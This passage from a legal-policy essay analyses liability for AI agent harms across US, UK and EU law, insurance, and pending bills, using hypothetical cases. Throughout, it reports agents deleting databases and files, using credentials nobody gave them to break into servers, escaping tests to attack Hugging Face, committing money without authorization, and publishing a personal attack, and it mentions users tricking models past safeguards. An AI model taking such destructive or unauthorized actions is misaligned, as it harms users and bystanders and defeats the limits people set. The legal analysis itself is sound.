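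Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in a California court normally has thirty days to respond after receiving a complaint, so a first ruling is probably months away.

### The other states

California acted later than some Republican-led states. On August 3, fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter about the Hugging Face attack. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), they demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely. They wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, which is a reason to investigate but not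 a finding that it did.

Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska signed that letter and then sued in October. They were among at least eight states that did so, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Those lawsuits are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, and the agents are a second complaint. OpenAI answered that it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

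### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses on AI agents and consumer law in March 2026. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent's treatment of customers just as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If a store's agent wrongly refuses refunds, for example, the store can't tell customers to complain to the model developer. The CMA also expects businesses to monitor their agents and correct problems quickly.

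The guidance mostly addresses deployers, but the law behind it also covers toolmakers. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading statements to consumers and practices that fall short of professional diligence. A toolmaker that sells a shopping agent in Britain and misdescribes its confirmation step could break both rules. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide such cases, impose fines and order compensation without first going to court.

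The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 contains similar bans, and the EU's highest court reads them strictly. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for his contract, so he briefly paid two providers at once, which cost him about €18. The court held that a single mistake affecting a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the company didn't intend it. An American regulator would be unlikely to pursue such a case. Under the court's reading, the father in Budapest could complain about a false statement on a confirmation step even if the bug affected nobody else. He would have to show that the statement was likely to influence a decision, such as whether to buy the agent.

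Since 2022, EU countries have also had to give consumers individual remedies against unfair practices, including compensation. These remedies could cover losses that the product liability directive excludes, such as the price of the ticket in PURCHASE. Each country sets its own conditions, so a consumer may have to prove more in one than in another.

### Who gets the money

A regulator can win a case without the victims receiving anything. Section 5 doesn't let individuals sue, and the FTC can no longer obtain refunds the way it did from Amazon. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC had used for decades authorizes injunctions but not repayment. To obtain refunds, the FTC now usually has to win an administrative case first and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent,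 which it would fail to do against a toolmaker whose product had an unintentional bug.

Companies still agree to refunds when they settle. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over accidental charges that players incurred with a single button press. A toolmaker that feared litigation enough might also agree to refunds, but the consumer in PURCHASE can't force it to.

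| Enforcer | Fine for a first violation | Money for victims | Does it protect the firm in DELETION? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | None under section 5 alone; over $50,000 per violation of an existing order | Mostly through settlements | Probably, since courts have treated small businesses as consumers |
| California attorney general | Up to $2,500 per violation | Restitution of money the company obtained | Partly |
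| CMA | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Can order compensation | No |
| EU national authorities | Maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, in coordinated cross-border cases | Depends on national law | Usually not |

When California's attorney general wins penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, half goes to the state and half to the county where the court sits. Even if Bonta wins all the money he asks for, Hugging Face won't receive any of the penalties. Restitution may not help it either, because restitution returns money that the defendant took from someone, and OpenAI took none from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's spending on investigators is a loss that only damages would cover.

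The same distinction hurts the firm in DELETION. The toolmaker received none of the firm's $75,000, only the subscription fee, so restitution might return $240. State laws that let victims claim damages could provide more, but they vary widely in how they treat businesses. A business can sue under Texas's consumer protection statute if it has less than $25 million in assets, which would include a ten-person firm. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages only to individuals who buy for personal, family or household purposes.

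British and EU rules on unfair practices distinguish consumers from business buyers in nearly the same way as the California statute. Separate rules ban misleading advertising to businesses, but a British firm can't use them to claim compensation and would have to sue for misrepresentation, breach of contract or negligence. A freelancer who buys an agent for work has to do the same, while someone who buys the same agent to book holidays can complain to the CMA.

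## Negligence, proof and the division of a loss among several parties

The company in ENTRY can sue for negligence even though it can't prove that anyone meant to break into its server, and the customer in DELETION can sue despite having no contract with the toolmaker. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The claimant doesn't have to show that software is a product or that anybody intended the harm. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) finds that people suing over AI increasingly choose negligence because it is flexible and widely available. However, nobody knows in advance what a jury will consider careful.

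### What each party has to do

A toolmaker owes reasonable care to people whose property its program could foreseeably damage. Under the economic loss rule, its duty is much narrower when the claimant has lost only money. California makes an exception for some special relationships. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), an airport restaurant could sue a contractor who took too long to renovate its premises, because the contractor knew exactly whose business the delay would hurt. The toolmaker in DELETION has never heard of the firm's customer, so that customer looks more like the businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak, whose claims for lost income the California Supreme Court rejected in 2019.

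To prove a breach, the firm would have to show more than a bug, since careful programmers write bugs too. It could show, for example, that the toolmaker released an update without testing the confirmation step, or left the step broken after customers reported it. Causation is no harder to prove than in a product liability claim.

The model developer is further from the harm. A careful developer tests how often its model proposes destructive commands or uses credentials nobody gave it, and tells toolmakers what it finds. The developer may argue that the toolmaker's broken check caused the loss. But another party's failure usually excuses a defendant only if that failure was unforeseeable, and developers know that checks fail. The developer has a stronger argument when a user deliberately tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives this as an example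 of an act that might break the chain of causation.

A deployer has to choose a suitable agent, limit what it can access and stop it when something goes wrong. The deployer can foresee more than the toolmaker about its own business, such as which database would be disastrous to lose.

Negligence law requires an ordinary user only to act as a reasonable user would. The user in ENTRY asked for a report and had no reason to expect a break-in, so the company has a stronger claim against the toolmaker, which could have stopped the agent from using credentials nobody had given it. A negligence claim against OpenAI over Hugging Face would not require proof that anyone knew where the agents would go. If OpenAI resumed its tests two days after taking a compromised system offline, as the nonprofit LASST alleges, a jury could easily find that careless.

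The company in ENTRY may still lose because it has suffered mostly investigation costs. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. His proposal would help the company in ENTRY more than the customer in DELETION, because a break-in fits that description well and a mistaken deletion less so.

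### Is a second confirmation worth the trouble?

Under Learned Hand's formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a toolmaker with 20,000 business customers considers adding a second confirmation, in separate code, that requires the user to type a live database's name before the agent deletes it.

Building and maintaining this confirmation step costs $200,000 a year, or $10 per customer. Each customer deletes a live database 20 times a year and spends 15 seconds on each confirmation. At $60 an hour, that time costs $5 a year. The total burden is $15 per customer per year.

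Without the second step, each customer has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a $100,000 loss like the one in DELETION. If the step catches 80% of these mistakes, it prevents an expected loss of $80 a year. Since $80 is well over $15, a careful toolmaker would add the step.

The result is different if the toolmaker requires a second confirmation before every command. At 25,000 commands a year and three seconds each, the extra confirmations would cost each customer $1,250. People would also stop reading them, so the confirmations might catch only 10% of bad deletions and prevent $10 of expected loss. The formula therefore supports extra confirmation for rare, irreversible actions but not for everything an agent does.

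These numbers are guesses, and in a real case the probability would be the hardest to establish. The 80% figure also holds only if the two steps fail independently. If one bug disables both, the second step adds no protection.

The formula is based on the cost of the missing precaution, not the value of the whole product. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* anticipates that AI companies might argue that the benefits of agents outweigh even large risks, but a toolmaker can keep nearly all those benefits while having its agent ask before deleting a database.

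A toolmaker also can't excuse its failure to ask users for confirmation by showing that its competitors don't ask either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though few tugboat companies supplied radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. *Operational Agency* applies the case to AI, arguing that a company with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them.

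### Do past incidents make the next one foreseeable?

A defendant has to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. By that standard, toolmakers can hardly claim now that an unwanted deletion is unforeseeable. Cursor's staff acknowledged a critical Plan Mode bug four months before the PocketOS deletion. Crane's post lists other incidents, including one in which a user asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and it deleted a dissertation and an operating system. In November 2026, a Claude agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

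Break-ins are becoming foreseeable too, particularly for model developers. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups cites reports that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are allegations, but a developer that has investigated such an incident would have difficulty arguing that the next one was unforeseeable.

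How much an incident counts against someone depends on what that person should have known. A toolmaker sees its own bug reports, and a business that deploys coding agents should follow news about them. A consumer who has never heard of PocketOS is much harder to fault. A company can't limit what was foreseeable by writing a document about it, because the test, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns companies that jurors may see unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

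A list of incidents shows that a harm can happen but not how often it does. Only the toolmaker knows whether five bad deletions came from a thousand sessions or a hundred million. It has some reason not to investigate, because its findings may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious weaknesses of relying on lawsuits to control AI.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the more basic question of whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. If a careful toolmaker's agent still destroys one database in every 100,000, the owner of that database gets nothing under negligence law. MacKenzie, a retired judge, thinks in *AI Tort Liability* (2025) that existing negligence law may be enough for agents. His view is more convincing for broken confirmation steps, which ordinary testing can find, than for a model's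 rare bad choices.

### When is the user careless?

PocketOS had left a powerful token where its agent could find it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the production environment. Crane says Railway never warned him how much the token could do. A jury that believes him probably won't consider him careless with the token. A user who knows that a credential can delete everything, or who ignores a narrower one offered on the same screen, has a much weaker excuse.

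Crane's position is weaker on backups. By his own account, Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest backup PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old. He says that sentence was buried and that Railway marketed the backups as protection for customers' data. A jury could accept both points and still expect a company that holds customers' reservations to keep a recent copy somewhere else.

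A missing backup makes a deletion more expensive without causing it, much as an unfastened seat belt makes a crash more dangerous. Some states reduce an injured driver's damages for not wearing a belt, while others don't let the jury hear about it. If a nightly backup would have reduced the firm's loss from $75,000 to $2,000, the toolmaker will argue that the firm should bear part of the $73,000 difference. The firm shouldn't bear all of it, since no backup would have been needed if the confirmation step had worked.

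Relying on an advertised safeguard is normally reasonable. A firm that leaves the confirmation step on has taken the precaution its toolmaker offered, and it can't inspect the code. Its reliance is harder to defend if it had already seen the step fail and kept the agent connected to live data, or if the safeguard was only a sentence in a prompt. However, a small firm can reasonably believe a toolmaker that markets such a sentence as a guardrail.

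Employers also shouldn't be able to shift the blame to whichever employee clicked "approve". *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the human in the loop as someone who has to use a system and is held legally responsible for the outcome. An employee who has to review 400 requests a day will miss some, and whoever designed the job is then mainly at fault.

### Should a business answer for an agent as it does for an employee?

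Under *vicarious liability*, an employer has to pay if its delivery driver carelessly hits a pedestrian while working, even if it hired and supervised the driver carefully. If the rule applied to software agents, a claimant could sue the business that used the agent without proving that anyone there had been careless.

In a guide, the insurer Chubb says it expects organizations to be held responsible for an AI system's harmful output because they authorized the system and relied on it, as if it were a delegated employee. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the attribution of agents' actions to their owners is "not in serious dispute". That is roughly right for contracts but too strong for accidents, because under the instrument rule a car owner isn't automatically liable when the brakes fail.

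The best argument for the analogy is fairness between businesses. A firm that replaces a clerk with a software agent saves a salary. Without vicarious liability, it also avoids paying for mistakes that would have been its responsibility if the clerk had made them, even though the victims are harmed just as much.

An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something legally wrong, and software can't. To apply this rule to an agent, a court would have to decide what a careful program would have done. Ramakrishnan lists a "baseline problem" among his objections to vicarious liability. Comparing an agent with a careful clerk is difficult because the clerk would never delete thousands of files in two minutes, but would also miss errors that the agent catches. If the court compared the agent with other agents instead, it would have to choose which ones, since the best agent one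 year may compare poorly with those available the next.

It is also unclear who the employer would be. The user sets the goal, but the toolmaker decides what the agent can do and may change that at short notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that because an AI agent can't owe a duty, the law has to place the duty on someone else. The employer analogy doesn't show whether that should be the user, the deployer or the toolmaker.

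A narrower rule in American law fits software agents better. It makes an employer liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising a worker. A business that gives an untested agent its main password is like a trucking company that never checks its drivers' licenses, and a claimant can argue this without treating the software as a person.

### Proving what happened

The evidence is usually spread among several parties. The toolmaker may have the agent's prompts, its tool requests and a record of each permission decision, on its servers or in files on the user's computer. The model developer may keep the model's inputs and outputs, often for a limited time. The host knows which command arrived, when, and with which token. In the PocketOS case, Railway could identify the token from its records, but only Cursor's records could show whether its program should have stopped the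 command.

Sometimes little evidence survives. Li mentions that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. He notes that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

A language model may respond differently each time, which seems to make it impossible to repeat the accident. But the program around the model is usually much more predictable. An expert can take the recorded request to delete the database, feed it into the same version of the program with the firm's settings, and see whether the confirmation appears. If it doesn't, the expert has found a tooling defect without running the model at all. (Some bugs depend on timing, so the expert may need hundreds of attempts, and one successful confirmation doesn't clear the toolmaker.)

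The expert can investigate the model's choice by restarting it from the same conversation 1,000 times. The developer could easily have missed the problem in testing if the model proposes the deletion in only two of those runs, but would struggle to explain missing it if the model does so in 300. This experiment requires the original version of the model, which the developer may have retired.

American courts can order the parties to exchange documents and data before trial, and can require outsiders such as the host to produce theirs. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records, so a victim should ask everyone involved to do so immediately. In federal court, a judge can remedy the harm when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records. The judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavorable, but only if the party meant to keep them from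 the other side.

These rules don't help when the program never created a log. The shift in the burden of proof that *Acting with AI* proposes would fill that gap. Ramakrishnan instead proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for negligence. If a model did something that resembled a crime or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts have similarly long allowed carelessness to be inferred from some accidents. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, and he didn't have to prove who had dropped it.

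### Dividing the $100,000

Under *comparative fault*, a court assigns each party a percentage of the blame and reduces the claimant's compensation by the claimant's own share. Most states refuse any compensation to a claimant whose share reaches a limit of 50% or 51%. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia generally refuse compensation to a claimant who was even slightly careless.

Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the claimant can collect the full award from any defendant, who can then seek *contribution* from the others for whatever it paid above its share. A contractual indemnity can override this division. US states differ widely. California, for instance, keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, while Florida has abolished it for most negligence cases.

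Suppose the firm in DELETION had no recent backup, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the toolmaker, 20% to the firm and 10% to the model developer. Suppose also that the court allows both negligence claims despite the economic loss rule, and that the firm owes its customer compensation for its share.

The firm lost $75,000. It bears 20% of that, or $15,000, and can claim $52,500 from the toolmaker and $7,500 from the model developer. The customer lost $25,000 and did nothing wrong, so it can claim $17,500 from the toolmaker, $5,000 from the firm and $2,500 from the model developer. The table shows who finally bears the combined loss, before legal costs, and how that changes if the toolmaker can't pay or its contract protects it.

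| Situation | Firm | Customer | Toolmaker | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | $20,000 | $0 | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| Toolmaker insolvent, several liability | $72,500 | $17,500 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Toolmaker insolvent, joint and several liability | $31,667 | $0 | $0 | $68,333 |
| Toolmaker insolvent, its share divided among the others at fault | $66,667 | $0 | $0 | $33,333 |
| $240 cap on the firm's claim, several liability | $72,260 | $0 | $17,740 | $10,000 |
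| The same cap, and the firm must indemnify the toolmaker | $89,760 | $0 | $240 | $10,000 |

If the toolmaker is insolvent, several liability leaves an innocent customer with most of its loss. Joint and several liability protects the customer but makes a model developer with 10% of the fault pay over two-thirds of the total. That figure assumes that the firm and the developer split the customer's $25,000 two to one, in proportion to their fault. Some states avoid both results by dividing the insolvent party's share among everyone at fault, including a careless claimant.

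The cap affects the firm almost as the toolmaker's insolvency would, even though the toolmaker may be able to pay. In a state with joint and several liability, the firm could try to collect more from the model developer. The developer would then seek contribution from the toolmaker, which would argue that the cap protects it from that claim too.

### Finding fault in the log

A jury needs some basis for percentages like these. *Acting with AI*, which Yiheng Yao of Stanford University published in June 2026, proposes to find it in the log of what the user and the agent did. Yao considers four cases:

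- Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.
- In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.
- A chatbot drifts toward encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself, a scenario based on *Garcia* and a related lawsuit.
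- A coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

Yao would have a court examine the step that did harm. The court would ask whether a person set an overall goal and whether a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the step. It would also ask whether the step was within the agent's permissions and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary, such as doing something irreversible, without asking for confirmation.

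If the agent caused harm by using unauthorized means to reach the user's goal, as in the Davos sponsorship, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. A client who chooses only the result usually isn't liable for how a contractor achieves it, so responsibility would fall mainly on the company that gave the agent too much freedom. If the agent pursued a different goal instead of the user's, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons work for a private errand, which lawyers call a *frolic*. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect. When a person acts on an AI's advice, as in *Mata*, fault would depend on whether the program had disclosed its uncertainty and whether the person had checked the advice.

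Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care, which would require developers to build in confirmation before high-risk actions, accurate signals of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. A judge can verify most of these without understanding how the model works, so the standard is more practical than asking whether the model behaved reasonably.

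The comparisons with human workers are less convincing. When a contractor is careless, the victim can sue the contractor, but an agent has no money, so Yao has to make the toolmaker the defendant instead. That may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from the contractor rule. Strict product liability doesn't follow from the rule on frolics either.

The sorting also depends partly on the subgoals an agent declares, which may not reflect what produced its action. DELETION is also hard to classify because Yao leaves defects in bounded tools to ordinary product liability, but here a model planned the deletion and a defective tool allowed it. A court might also dismiss a claim like Heyneman's under the economic loss rule before reaching any of these questions.

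Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, that the company with the most to lose often controls the log, and that users may get used to confirmation screens and approve everything. Yao also doesn't claim to solve the problem of a defendant who can't pay, and points to strict liability, insurance or compensation funds for that.

### What insurance covers in 2026

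Insurance can compensate a victim when the defendant is insolvent. *Liability insurance* pays claims against the policyholder, while *first-party insurance* pays for the policyholder's own losses. Until recently, business policies covered some AI losses simply because they didn't mention AI. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI".

Insurance coverage for harm caused by generative AI is changing quickly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, lets an insurer refuse to pay when generative AI injures someone, damages property or causes "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that the form's definition covers any trained model that can create content or responses, including code,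 so it very likely covers the models inside agents. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

These exclusions matter less for deleted data than they seem to. Electronic data isn't tangible property under ISO's standard general liability policy, so the policy probably wouldn't have covered the firm's database even without them. A business is more likely to be covered by a cyber policy or, if it sells technology, by *errors and omissions* insurance, which covers claims that its product or service failed.

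Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as an intruder entering a network. The company in ENTRY has a good claim under its own policy because an agent entered without permission. The firm in DELETION gave its agent access, and there was no attacker. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the head of the AI insurer Armilla, who told Reuters that "the harder cases are where there is no conventional attacker". According to the article, most insurers are clarifying their cyber policies rather than adding exclusions. But some are discussing exclusions for failures that hit many customers at once, and some may treat a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed as a non-cyber event.

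New policies fill some of these gaps. HSB, part of Munich Re, offers AI liability coverage to small businesses for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Its examples include a cleaning robot that hits a customer and a sprinkler that ruins customers' belongings, but not a deleted database. According to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*, the coverage still needed regulators' approval when HSB introduced it, and businesses could buy it only through other insurers.

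Armilla comes closer to covering unauthorized actions. In January it raised the limit of its AI liability policy to $25 million per organization and expanded its coverage for autonomous agents, according to Armilla (2026). With the insurer Chaucer, it also offers two separate policies. One covers cyberattacks and technology failures, and the other covers AI errors, including agents' actions, when no cyber event has occurred. If a toolmaker has both policies, its insurers could argue over whether a skipped confirmation was a technology failure or an AI error, although Armilla presents the separation as a way to make the coverage clearer.

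The startup AIUC combines insurance with a technical standard and independent audits that try to make agents fail. Fortune (2025) reported that its prices would depend on how safe an agent proved, which would give toolmakers a financial reason to fix a confirmation step before anyone sued. But insurers have few past claims on which to base such prices. Li considers agents' thin audit trails and unpredictable behavior the central difficulty.

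An insurer that compensates a victim can usually take over the victim's claim and sue whoever caused the loss. If the company in ENTRY collects from its cyber insurer, that insurer may sue the toolmaker, with more money for experts and lawyers than the company had. It would still need to prove duty, breach and causation. In DELETION, an insurer that paid the firm would take over a claim that is still capped at $240.

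## Proposals to change who pays

Lawmakers have drafted bills that would remove the $240 cap on the firm's claim in DELETION, let buyers of software sue for purely economic losses, and let the victim of a break-in recover damages without proving intent. Other bills would make AI companies pay less.

The Trump administration also favors lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that it prefers them to new safety rules, but that experts say US law may not cover rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who will pay.

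Congress has passed none of the liability bills introduced since 2025, and any not enacted by January 3, 2027, will expire with the current Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The existing bills matter mainly as drafts the next Congress may borrow from.

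### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. Hawley compared AI to a toy car, saying that parents can sue the maker if the car breaks and injures a child (Senate Judiciary Committee).

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which covers both toolmakers and model developers. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The last two claims would not require proof of carelessness.

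The bill would greatly strengthen the consumer's claim in PURCHASE. It counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, so the consumer would no longer have to show damage to property. The toolmaker broke a warranty, because it promised that the agent would ask before buying and the agent didn't. The bill also voids terms that unreasonably limit liability or rule out a forum or procedure, so the $240 cap would probably be void, and perhaps the arbitration clause too. The consumer could recover the $900 and reasonable lawyers' fees. Few people would bring such a small claim if they couldn't recover those fees.

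If the firm in DELETION is a company, section 301 of the bill doesn't give it the right to sue. The section gives that right only to the federal and state attorneys general, individuals, and classes of individuals. This may be a drafting mistake, because the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer" and its findings mention small businesses. It would be easy to correct.

Even without a correction, the bill could help the firm indirectly, because section 201 also makes unreasonable limits on liability under state law unenforceable. The firm could bring an ordinary contract claim in a state court and argue that the cap is now unenforceable. If the court agreed, the claim could be worth up to $75,000 instead of $240.

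The company in ENTRY can't use section 301 either, and it has no contract claim. But an individual whose personal data was in the copied files could sue. The toolmaker would find it harder to argue that nobody designed the agent to break in, because the bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product".

The bill could also make users liable. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, section 302 lets the claimant hold the deployer liable for everything the developer would have owed. In DELETION, if the toolmaker went bankrupt and the customer were an individual, the firm could owe that customer the full $25,000 and have a right to recover it only from the bankrupt toolmaker. The user in ENTRY, who had only asked for a report, could be liable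 to those individuals in the same way.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects more broadly that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The objection has some force because the bill's definition of an AI system includes software that uses "statistical or symbolic models, or other algorithmic or computational methods" to help with decisions, which might cover a budgeting spreadsheet. The bill also sets no limit on claims for financial injury, so it allows the open-ended liability that the economic loss rule prevents. Congress could address both points by narrowing the definition and capping damages, and neither change would hurt the consumer in PURCHASE.

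The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. National Law Review identifies a possible due process problem with this. But the Supreme Court has allowed retroactive liability before. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), it let Congress make coal companies pay benefits to sick miners who had left the industry before the law existed. Retroactive liability may still be unfair to toolmakers, since they can't go back and test last year's update before releasing it.

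The bill tracker PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill only as introduced.

### Strict liability and punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Developers would then pay for the kinds of harm that make the activity dangerous, however careful they had been.

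Weil's more original proposal concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. A developer that would go bankrupt either way has no financial reason to care whether it causes $200 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Weil would therefore charge developers for such risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

Suppose a developer can pay at most $100 billion, and its system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The developer could not pay for $900 billion of that damage, which, divided by 10,000, is an expected loss of $90 million. If the same weakness has a 1-in-10 chance of first causing a small accident, a court would have to award $900 million in punitive damages for that accident to make the developer account for the whole risk.

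American law makes such an award very difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the small accident caused $1 million of damage, Weil's method would produce a ratio of 900 to 1. A legislature could authorize larger awards and give juries a formula, which would address part of the Court's concern about arbitrary punishment. However, nobody could give the jury a reliable figure for the 1-in-10,000 chance, and any error in that figure would change the award proportionally.

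The Hugging Face intrusion is close to what Weil has in mind, because the damage was limited but agents that escape a test environment could do far worse. ENTRY might qualify if the agent's skill at getting into other people's computers pointed to a larger danger. His theory is of little use in DELETION or PURCHASE, since a skipped confirmation step isn't much of a warning of catastrophe.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made a model's developer strictly liable to people who weren't using the model if the model did something that would be a tort or crime if a human did it. The developer would not have been liable if the user, or a company that had adapted the model, intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill didn't become law that year.

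The model developer would probably escape strict liability in ENTRY, even though the bill seems written for such a case, in which the user foresaw nothing and the company is a bystander. The exception would apply because the toolmaker had adapted the model and could probably foresee that an agent with no check on credentials might misuse one. The company would then be back to suing the toolmaker for negligence. The exception is sensible when a user tricks a model into committing a crime, but less so when it rewards a developer for selling a risky model to a careless toolmaker.

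Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also focused on bystanders in her draft CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them. She released it on October 7, the day a leading Senate Democrat presented a separate framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The draft is aimed at people like the company in ENTRY and the customer in DELETION. Making it easier to sue would do little for the customer, whose loss is purely financial, unless the law also removed the economic loss rule.

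### Protection for companies that meet standards

Other proposals would protect companies from lawsuits if they take safety measures, an arrangement called a *safe harbor*. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares safe harbors with ordinary liability and no-fault compensation.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in 2025, would protect developers from liability for errors their AI makes when licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use it. A developer would have to publish and maintain documentation of its training data, known failures, risk controls and design choices, and would lose protection for reckless or fraudulent conduct. The professional would remain responsible to the client. The case for the bill is that a trained professional who knows a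 tool's weaknesses can check its work.

That reasoning suits a radiologist reading an AI's opinion about a scan, but it is much weaker for an agent that acts before the professional sees anything. None of the three invented cases involves a licensed professional, so the RISE Act would not affect them. But if the firm in DELETION were an engineering practice, it could lose its claim against the toolmaker even though no engineer could have detected the bug.

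California's SB 813 would have covered more situations. Under the May 2025 version, as Haykel describes it, the state attorney general would license private organizations to audit and certify AI developers. A certified developer would have a defense against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. To get around the economic loss rule, the firm in DELETION argues that its database is property, but that argument would also bring its claim within a certified toolmaker's defense.

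Haykel doubts that such a system would work. Auditors would need developers' business, so they might compete by being lenient. An audit can be out of date within weeks, and the attorney general may not have the expertise to notice. He also points to OpenAI's Operator, the shopping agent that bought the $31.43 eggs even though OpenAI had built in a safeguard against purchases without permission and had judged the agent ready for release. An auditor with less access than OpenAI could easily have certified it.

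A defender of safe harbors could reply that ordinary liability doesn't make companies disclose much either, because lawyers advise them to say little. Haykel takes this objection seriously and suggests weaker protections. The state could cap the damages a certified developer owes instead of abolishing them. Or, following Weil, it could protect the developer only from suits by customers who had chosen its product, so that bystanders could still sue.

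Under that second version, the company in ENTRY and the customer in DELETION would keep their claims, while the firm and the consumer in PURCHASE would lose theirs. Toolmakers' contracts already limit what customers can recover to a few hundred dollars. The law would therefore give toolmakers little protection they don't already have, so it might not persuade many of them to accept an audit.

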